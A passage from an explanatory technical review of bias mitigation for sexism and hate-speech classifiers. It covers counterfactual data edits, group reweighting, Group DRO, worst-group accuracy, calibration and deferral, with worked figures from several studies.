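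The first test used tweets from new sources that contained a gender word (for sexism) or an identity term (for hate speech). This "identity subset" had 1,178 sexist and 1,046 non-sexist tweets for one task, and 625 hateful and 865 harmless tweets for the other. The second test was HateCheck, with only the cases about women used for sexism. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for CAD. The TPRs are one minus the published false negative rates:

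| Test | Model | Macro F1 | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, identity subset | BERT | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.36 → 0.67 |
| Sexism, identity subset | Logistic regression | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.29 → 0.44 |
| Hate speech, identity subset | BERT | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.56 → 0.76 |
| Hate speech, identity subset | Logistic regression | 0.40 → 0.58 | 0.12 → 0.31 | 0.07 → 0.47 |
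| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.43 → 0.59 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.68 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.65 → 0.87 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.72 |

F1 improved in every row, but FPR got worse in seven of the eight. When trained on CAD, the sexism BERT model wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless tweets that mention gender, an increase that F1 alone doesn't show.

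The exception is BERT on HateCheck's hate speech cases, where FPR fell by two thirds. Sen and colleagues looked at the sentences that only the ordinary model got wrong and found praise such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Most hate speech edits change emotional or judgemental words, so the CAD model was trained on many examples of how such a word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

HateCheck may also suit this kind of training unusually well. Wang and Song count 600 linked pairs of sentences with opposite labels in it, similar to the pairs that make up CAD. Logistic regression trained on the same data still did worse on FPR, perhaps because it adds up the weights of separate words and can't learn to weigh "Muslims" differently when "adore" is also present.

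### How much a lower threshold could explain

TPR rose in all eight comparisons. CAD may have made the models better at detecting abuse, or just more likely to flag any text, as lowering the threshold would. The study doesn't report AUC, which would help separate the two explanations, but a rough estimate is possible.

Assume that the scores of harmless and harmful texts follow two bell curves of equal width, whose averages are d standard deviations apart. Then, at any threshold,

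TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + d),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For the ordinary sexism BERT model on the identity subset, an FPR of 0.16 and a TPR of 0.36 give d = 0.64. Lowering its threshold until FPR reached 0.37 would raise TPR to about 0.62 and macro F1 to about 0.62. The CAD model had 0.67 and 0.65. On this estimate, most of the apparent improvement in detecting sexism was available without any new training data.

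Training on CAD improved the hate speech BERT model more than lowering its threshold would have. Lowering the ordinary model's threshold until FPR reached 0.43 would raise TPR only to about 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the CAD model, and wouldn't improve macro F1. By the same formula, if the CAD model's threshold were raised until FPR was back at 0.36, it would still catch about 70% of the hateful tweets, compared with the ordinary model's 56%.

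So a site that trains on CAD should at least choose its threshold again afterwards. But a single threshold applies to all texts, so changing it can't fix a model whose scores have risen more for texts with identity terms than for other texts. To detect that problem, a tester has to compare harmless texts that contain the terms with harmless texts that don't. The 2022 study reports FPR only for texts that contain them.

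The two studies together allow an estimate for the latter. The 2021 study gives F1 scores for the full test sets from which the identity subsets came, and with the number of texts under each label these scores determine the number of false positives. Subtracting the false positives in the identity subset leaves those among texts without an identity term:

| BERT model | FPR with an identity term | FPR without one (estimated) | Difference |
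|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, ordinary | 16% | 6% | 10 points |
| Sexism, CAD | 37% | 9% | 28 points |
| Hate speech, ordinary | 36% | 31% | 5 points |
| Hate speech, CAD | 43% | 22% | 21 points |

Rounding in the published scores could change the figures in the estimated column by up to nine points, but not enough to reverse either increase in the difference. The calculation also assumes that the models made similar errors in both studies, which used the same set-up but possibly different trained models. With those reservations, CAD seems to have made the models treat identity terms more unequally. For hate speech, a lower threshold does not seem to explain this, because it would have raised the FPR on both kinds of text, and the rate on text without an identity term appears to have fallen.

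None of this measures a gap between groups. A classifier could wrongly flag more texts about women, Muslims and immigrants, but do so equally often for all three. HateCheck would allow a comparison between groups, but the study doesn't break its HateCheck results down by group. The study also didn't include a swap test, so it can't show whether the models came to react more strongly to "Muslim" than to "Christian".

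### Why a mixture of edits works better

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how CAD can teach a classifier to ignore words that matter. Suppose a text says that two children are eating, and the task is to judge whether a second sentence contradicts it. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the numbers stay the same in both versions, like "horror" in the film reviews, so the classifier learns to ignore them.

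They prove this for a simple linear model with useful features and misleading ones. The model learns to ignore the misleading features entirely, but it also ignores any useful features that the edits leave unchanged. In their set-up, where the useful and misleading features are equally informative, training with the edited examples does worse than training without them when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal.

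Their experiments with RoBERTa fit the theory. In the contradiction task, a model trained only on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on other insertions, while one trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 74.9%. On edits involving negation, the model trained on insertions scored 55.0% and the other scored 69.3%. Accuracy on a new dataset rose as the training set covered more types of edit, even when the number of examples stayed the same.

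Some useful clues for classifying hate speech lie outside the identity term, so edits to that term leave them unchanged. In "a man on the bus shouted that immigrants are vermin", for example, the first half of the sentence shows that the writer is reporting abuse. If a classifier is trained mostly on edits that remove the hate by changing the identity term, such as replacing "immigrants" with "my brother", little in its training teaches it to recognize reported speech.

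Sen and colleagues also trained models on each type of edit separately, with edited texts making up 20% of the data. On HateCheck, BERT models trained only on construct-driven edits had the highest FPR for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, models trained on an equal mix of the two types had a lower FPR with no loss of F1. The ranking was less clear on the identity subset. On texts with gender words from the original sexism data, FPR was 21% with ordinary training, 25% with the mix, 27% with construct-agnostic edits and 29% with construct-driven ones. Mixing the edits therefore reduced the rise in false positives on these texts but did not eliminate it.

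A more direct remedy would be to ask editors to flip the label without changing the identity term. The term would then appear equally often in both versions, as "horror" did. Construct-agnostic edits come close to this, but none of these studies tested this rule.

### Edits written by language models

Human edits are expensive. Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778 on their film reviews and a second, similar dataset. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) used Polyjuice, the language model Flan-T5, and ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to write edits for detecting sexism and hate speech. Using ChatGPT cost $162, including a separate experiment in which it labelled the test sets.

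Many of the edits failed to flip the label. Two of the researchers checked 600 and found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits still deserved the original label. ChatGPT failed least often of the three, in 14% of cases for sexism and 42% for hate speech. Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a claim that they are less willing, which went into the training data labelled as non-sexist. ChatGPT sometimes refused to write hate speech. The researchers filtered out refusals but missed some polite explanations of why hate speech is wrong, which ended up in the training data labelled as hateful.

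On data from new sources, RoBERTa models trained on human edits did best for hate speech, and ChatGPT's edits helped less. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. The machine edits could also strengthen the link between identity terms and hate. Hateful edits that added an identity term were especially easy for the model to learn, and Sen and colleagues warn that this could increase false positives. They did not test this, since they report only macro F1. Edits that keep the identity term in both versions should do no harm, as when ChatGPT turned "My mate is muslim" into an insult by adding a slur.

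Later methods produce better edits, but their evaluations mostly measure accuracy and robustness. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) generated edited film reviews that beat the crowd workers' edits on most new sources. *SALAD* (2025) tells a language model which kinds of words to change, then trains the classifier to keep its representations of the original and edited texts apart. If those words include identity terms, this training could strengthen the side effect.

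*iFlip* (2026) uses a language model to revise each edit repeatedly, with feedback on earlier attempts, and flips labels more often than the methods it was compared with. It trains classifiers on the edits and tests them on ordinary test sets and human-written counterfactuals. Neither kind of test separately measures performance on harmless texts that contain identity terms, and no later study seems to have repeated the 2022 measurement with edits from a current language model. Edits that flip the label more reliably would remove the mislabelled examples, but training on correct edits can still lead a classifier to associate the word "immigrants" with harmful text.

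## Reweighting groups and optimizing for the worst one

Group reweighting and Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) change how much each training text counts, but not the text itself. Both need training comments labelled with the group they mention. In a 2026 test on toxicity, both methods made harmless comments about a group less likely to rank above toxic background comments. But they also made toxic comments about a group more likely to rank too low, and they didn't consistently narrow the gaps between groups' overall error rates.

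### Equal weight for every group

Here a "group" usually means a combination of identity and label, such as "Muslim, toxic" or "Muslim, harmless". Reweighting gives each comment in group g the weight

w = N / (G × n_g),

where N is the number of training comments, G is the number of groups and n_g is the size of group g. Take 1,000 comments, 100 of which mention a particular identity:

| Comments | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
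|---|---|---|---|
| Background, harmless | 840 | 0.30 | 250 |
| Background, toxic | 60 | 4.17 | 250 |
| With the identity, harmless | 60 | 4.17 | 250 |
| With the identity, toxic | 40 | 6.25 | 250 |

Before weighting, 40% of the comments that mention the identity are toxic, compared with 6.7% of the others. After weighting, half of each group is toxic, so mentioning the identity no longer predicts the label. The downsampling that worked well in Tan and colleagues' experiment does the same thing by discarding comments.

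The weights also distort the scores. They multiply the odds of toxicity by 14 for background comments (4.17 / 0.30) but only by 1.5 for comments that mention the identity. Suppose two comments, one from each group, both have a 20% chance of being toxic. A model that fitted the weighted data perfectly would score the background comment at 0.78 and the other at 0.27. Harmless comments that mention the identity would therefore rarely outrank toxic background comments, but toxic comments that mention it could easily rank below harmless background ones.

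### Group DRO

Reweighting fixes the weights before training, although some groups may be harder to learn than others. Group DRO adjusts them as training goes on. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, state the aim as

minimize the largest L_g,

where L_g is the average loss on group g. This protects against a change in the mix of groups, because the worst possible mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

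Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to one. At each step, the training program multiplies every weight by exp(η × L_g), divides the results by their sum, and then updates the model using the new weights. η (eta) sets how fast the weights change. With two groups and η = 1:

| | Loss, A | Loss, B | New weight, A | New weight, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Step 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
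| Step 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

In step 1, the products are 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.0 = 1.36. Dividing them by their sum, 1.97, gives weights of 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B. Suppose training with these weights lowers B's loss to 0.7 and raises A's to 0.3. In step 2, the products are 0.31 × e^0.3 = 0.42 and 0.69 × e^0.7 = 1.39, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.23 and 0.77. B's weight keeps growing, though more slowly, until its loss is no higher than A's.

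This procedure can fail when a large network memorizes the training data, because once the loss is near zero for every group, changing the group weights has almost no effect. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, a task where negation words are a misleading clue. When they trained until the model fitted the data almost perfectly, Group DRO reached 66.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. When they stopped early, the figures were 77.7% and 66.0%, and average accuracy fell by only about a point. Sampling every group equally often, which has the same aim as reweighting, gave 64.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

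### Worst-group accuracy and equality

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group:

WGA = min over g of accuracy_g.

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) connects worst-group accuracy to the philosopher John Rawls's max-min criterion, which favours whichever arrangement is best for the worst-off. Worst-group accuracy also measures robustness to changes in the mix of groups, because accuracy on any mix is a weighted average of the group accuracies and can't fall below the lowest one. This holds only while the comments within each group stay the same, since new slang could lower every group's accuracy.

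In toxicity classification, a group's accuracy is 1 − FPR on its harmless comments and the TPR on its toxic ones. A classifier that treats an identity as a sign of toxicity will do badly on harmless comments that mention it, so *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) uses high worst-group accuracy as evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on identity. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the measure gives false positives and false negatives equal weight.

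High worst-group accuracy isn't the same as equality, as three invented classifiers show:

| Classifier | FPR, A | FPR, B | TPR, A | TPR, B | Worst-group accuracy | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 10% | 30% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 20 points |
| Equal | 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The unequal classifier is at least as good as the equal one for both groups, and better for A. Worst-group accuracy also penalizes the classifier that flags nothing, which equalized odds does not. High worst-group accuracy does limit how far a classifier can depart from equalized odds. If it is 70%, no FPR or TPR gap can exceed 30 points, and if it is 95%, none can exceed 5.

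Other methods train for equality between groups directly. *Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) adds a loss for hate speech detection equal to the squared difference between two groups' errors. Two equally large errors would also minimize this loss, so the paper pairs it with an objective for overall accuracy. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) applies Group DRO to toxic and harmless comments separately. It also allows negative weights, which can push the model to do worse on its best group. In ordinary Group DRO, making a better-off group worse never improves the objective. With BERT on Civil Comments texts about ethnic groups, the modified method gave the best trade-off between balanced accuracy and equality of the methods compared.

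Worst-group accuracy also depends on which groups are included. Studies of Civil Comments, including *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), commonly use the 16 groups that Koh and colleagues formed. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added a group for each pair of identities and label, for a total of 72, and every method's score dropped, including Group DRO's. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models treat these combinations much worse. Adding groups can never raise the lowest group accuracy, and smaller groups give noisier estimates.

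### Three classifiers on Civil Comments

Mokshit Surana compared ordinary training, reweighting and Group DRO in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, published in May 2026. The model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Surana split 200,000 Civil Comments texts into 160,000 for training, 20,000 for choosing settings and 20,000 for testing. Reweighting capped each comment's weight at 50, and Group DRO used an η of 0.001. The intervals come from resampling the test comments 1,000 times.

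A low BPSN AUC points to false positives for a group, and a low BNSP AUC to misses. A dash means there were fewer than 50 toxic comments:

| Comments about | BPSN, ordinary | BPSN, reweighted | BPSN, Group DRO | BNSP, ordinary | BNSP, reweighted | BNSP, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Black people | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 | – | – | – |
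| Gay and lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 | – | – | – |
| Muslims | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 | – | – | – |
| Jewish people | 0.850 | 0.928 | 0.883 | – | – | – |
| Men | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.914 |
| Women | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Christians | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.903 |

BPSN AUC rose for all eight groups, and BNSP AUC fell for all four where Surana could measure it. The intervals for these changes all exclude zero. Each group's scores moved down relative to the background, as expected from the arithmetic of the weights. The AUC within each group hardly changed, so the models didn't get better at telling toxic from harmless comments about the same people. Overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926 with reweighting and 0.928 with Group DRO.

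These shifts did little for decisions at a threshold of 0.5. The error gap is a group's error rate minus the background's, in percentage points:

| Comments about | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 19.9 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| Black people | 16.7 | 22.8 | 14.7 |
| Gay and lesbian people | 16.5 | 12.6 | 13.7 |
| Muslims | 9.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Men | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Christians | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
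| Women | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The error rate counts false positives and misses together, so one can rise as the other falls without changing the gap. The fall in BNSP AUC suggests this happened, but Surana doesn't report FPR and TPR separately, so the effect on equalized odds is unknown. Choosing a separate threshold for each group didn't help much either. For the ordinary model, it cut the gap for white people by 0.2 points and raised the gap for Muslims by 1.9.

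Simulations that don't involve text show how reweighting can make a model miss more cases. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used a variant that gives each group the same share of positive cases while keeping the overall share unchanged. In one setting, 13.5% of a minority group and 10% of the majority had a condition that the model had to detect. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' miss rates, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority, where the miss rate rose by 6 percentage points. Overall accuracy barely changed, so it didn't reveal the added misses. Surana's test set has a similar imbalance, since the published percentages imply that about a third of comments about white people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

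### Calibration and extreme scores

Surana measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. Adding each group's published gap to the background's ECE gives the group's own figure:

| Comments about | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listed group | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| White people | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| Black people | 0.095 | 0.255 | 0.145 |
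| Gay and lesbian people | 0.097 | 0.178 | 0.114 |
| Jewish people | 0.144 | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| Muslims | 0.071 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Men | 0.043 | 0.110 | 0.128 |
| Women | 0.039 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| Christians | 0.042 | 0.074 | 0.110 |

Reweighting tripled the gap between white people and the background, from 0.077 to 0.232. With Group DRO, none of the gaps clearly differs from zero, but this is because calibration got worse for the background and for seven of the eight groups. The exception is Jewish people, and that figure is based on 83 comments.

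Surana gives Group DRO's overall ECE as 0.134, which doesn't fit the other figures in the Group DRO column. If all of them were calculated the same way, the overall ECE couldn't exceed the weighted average of its parts. The background makes up 91% of the test set, so the remaining comments would need an average ECE of about 0.30, roughly twice the highest figure in the column.

Both methods also gave a few harmless comments extremely high scores. The ordinary model scored none of the harmless comments about white people, Muslims, or gay and lesbian people above 0.99. The reweighted model scored 2.5% to 4.3% of them above 0.99, depending on the group, and Group DRO scored 1.5% to 3.3% above it. For white people, that was about seven comments with the reweighted model and six with Group DRO, out of roughly 183, so the exact rates are uncertain. With both methods, the score for "His skin is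 white like the Clintons" rose from 0.91 to 0.99, and the score for a comment condemning Nazis in Charlottesville rose from 0.88 to 0.99. A site that automatically deletes anything above 0.99 would have kept both comments under the ordinary model.

### Deferring uncertain comments to people

A site can let the classifier decide the clear cases and send the rest to moderators. Surana defined confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the toxicity score, and deferred the comments with the lowest confidence. Coverage is the share that the classifier still decides. This worked well overall for the ordinary model, but not for comments about white people:

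| Coverage | Overall error rate | Error gap, white people | Error gap, Muslims | Error gap, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 points | 9.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 points | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 points | 3.7 points | 0.1 points |

The error rate for comments about white people was about five times the background rate at full coverage and more than fifteen times the background rate at 70% coverage, even though the gap in percentage points had shrunk. The classifier made many of the errors with high confidence, so the filter never sent them to a moderator.

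Deferral also helped the reweighted model, but less. With Group DRO, the error rate on the remaining comments rose as the site deferred more. Surana attributes the rise to the model's poor calibration, but poor calibration alone needn't cause it, since halving every logit would damage a model's calibration without changing which comments it is least confident about.

An offset in the scores could cause this. Suppose a model learned from data in which half the comments were toxic, and a site uses it where 8% are. A comment scored at 0.80 then has only a 26% chance of being toxic, so the model is usually wrong when it flags one with apparent confidence. A comment scored at 0.50 goes to a moderator even though it is 92% likely to be harmless. Surana tried temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant, and found that the best constant was 1 for all three models. Dividing leaves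 a score of 0.50 unchanged, so it can't remove an offset. Subtracting a constant from the logits might, but Surana didn't test this.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study, found the opposite for Group DRO. It tested deferral on five datasets, including Civil Comments with groups defined by toxicity and mentions of Christianity. With ordinary training, deferral raised average accuracy but helped the worst group much less, and sometimes harmed it. With Group DRO, deferral steadily improved the worst group's accuracy, about as fast as if the benefits had been spread evenly across groups.

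Jones and colleagues also explain why a group's low accuracy before deferral matters. For confidence distributions of a common symmetric shape, they prove that deferral raises a group's accuracy if the model is right more than half the time on that group, and lowers it otherwise. When the model is right less than half the time, its most confident answers for that group are the most likely to be wrong.

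The two studies may disagree because Surana's Group DRO run didn't work as intended. Background comments still held 83% of the group weight, not far below their 91% share of the data. This may be because the program updated the weights after every batch of 16 comments, and most batches would contain no comments from a small group. Jones and colleagues had only four groups, all much larger. Surana's result is therefore good evidence that Group DRO can break deferral, but weak evidence that it usually does.

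Lower confidence may be a more general side effect. On simple artificial images, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO corrected about half of the minority-group errors in one dataset but lowered the model's confidence and its accuracy on majority groups.

### The transfer to HateXplain

Surana also ran the ordinary model, without further training, on 1,924 posts from HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, and the BPSN AUCs were close to 0.5. This is a serious failure of out-of-domain robustness, but it isn't useful evidence about fairness, because a model that barely separates hateful posts from the rest produces close to random rankings for every group.

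The labels changed as well. Surana counted only hate speech as toxic, so offensive posts became "harmless", although a model trained on Civil Comments can reasonably be expected to score them highly. Suppose 40% of the "harmless" posts are offensive and a model gives them the same scores as hate speech, but ranks every normal post lower. Its AUC would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.80. The new labels could therefore explain only part of the fall. The test didn't include the reweighted or Group DRO models, so it also can't show whether either method transfers better.

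The main results are also limited because they come from one small model, and the smallest groups have 83, 129 and 146 test comments. During training, a comment that mentioned several identities counted only towards the first. The intervals cover the choice of test comments but not variation between training runs. Baldini and colleagues found that a new random seed alone could move an equalized odds gap by 0.05. The rise in BPSN AUC for white people is twice that size, though on a different measure. Most changes in the error gaps are smaller. Surana didn't run a swap test, so it's unknown whether either method made predictions less sensitive to the identity term itself.

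### Balance or the worst-group objective?

Group DRO usually trains on batches that contain every group equally often, so it often changes the sampling as well as the objective. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, separated these two changes. They studied filters for image generators, using the same prompts in Standard American English and five other dialects, which amounts to a swap test for dialect. A DistilBERT filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English.

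They then retrained the filter in three ways on data dominated by Standard American English: with ordinary training, with balanced batches, and with balanced batches plus the worst-group objective. The 12 groups were the combinations of dialect and toxicity label, and they averaged the results over ten runs. Most of the improvement came from the balanced batches. A language model had translated the prompts, so real dialect writing might give different results, but the comparison is a reason to try balanced batches before adding the more complicated worst-group objective.

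The effect of balancing groups depends on what the developer balances. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) resampled smaller groups until they were as large as the others. With BERT, this lowered the TPR gap between women and men on tweets from 21.4 to 19.1 points, but raised the gap between religions on Jigsaw's comments from 7.3 to 9.7. Equalizing only group sizes doesn't change the share of toxic examples in each group, so a mention of Islam could still predict toxicity just as well. Both gaps are also uncertain because there are few toxic examples.

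Balancing by identity and label normally requires someone to label the identities. *UNMASK* avoids this by having a language model propose surface patterns, written as short programs that return true or false for each text. It keeps the patterns that are associated with a label and whose removal changes the classifier's predictions. It then forms groups from the patterns and retrains only the classifier's last layer on a balanced sample. On Civil Comments, worst-group accuracy reached 70.1%, the same as with hand-labelled identities and well above the 56.0% that Koh and colleagues reported for ordinary training.
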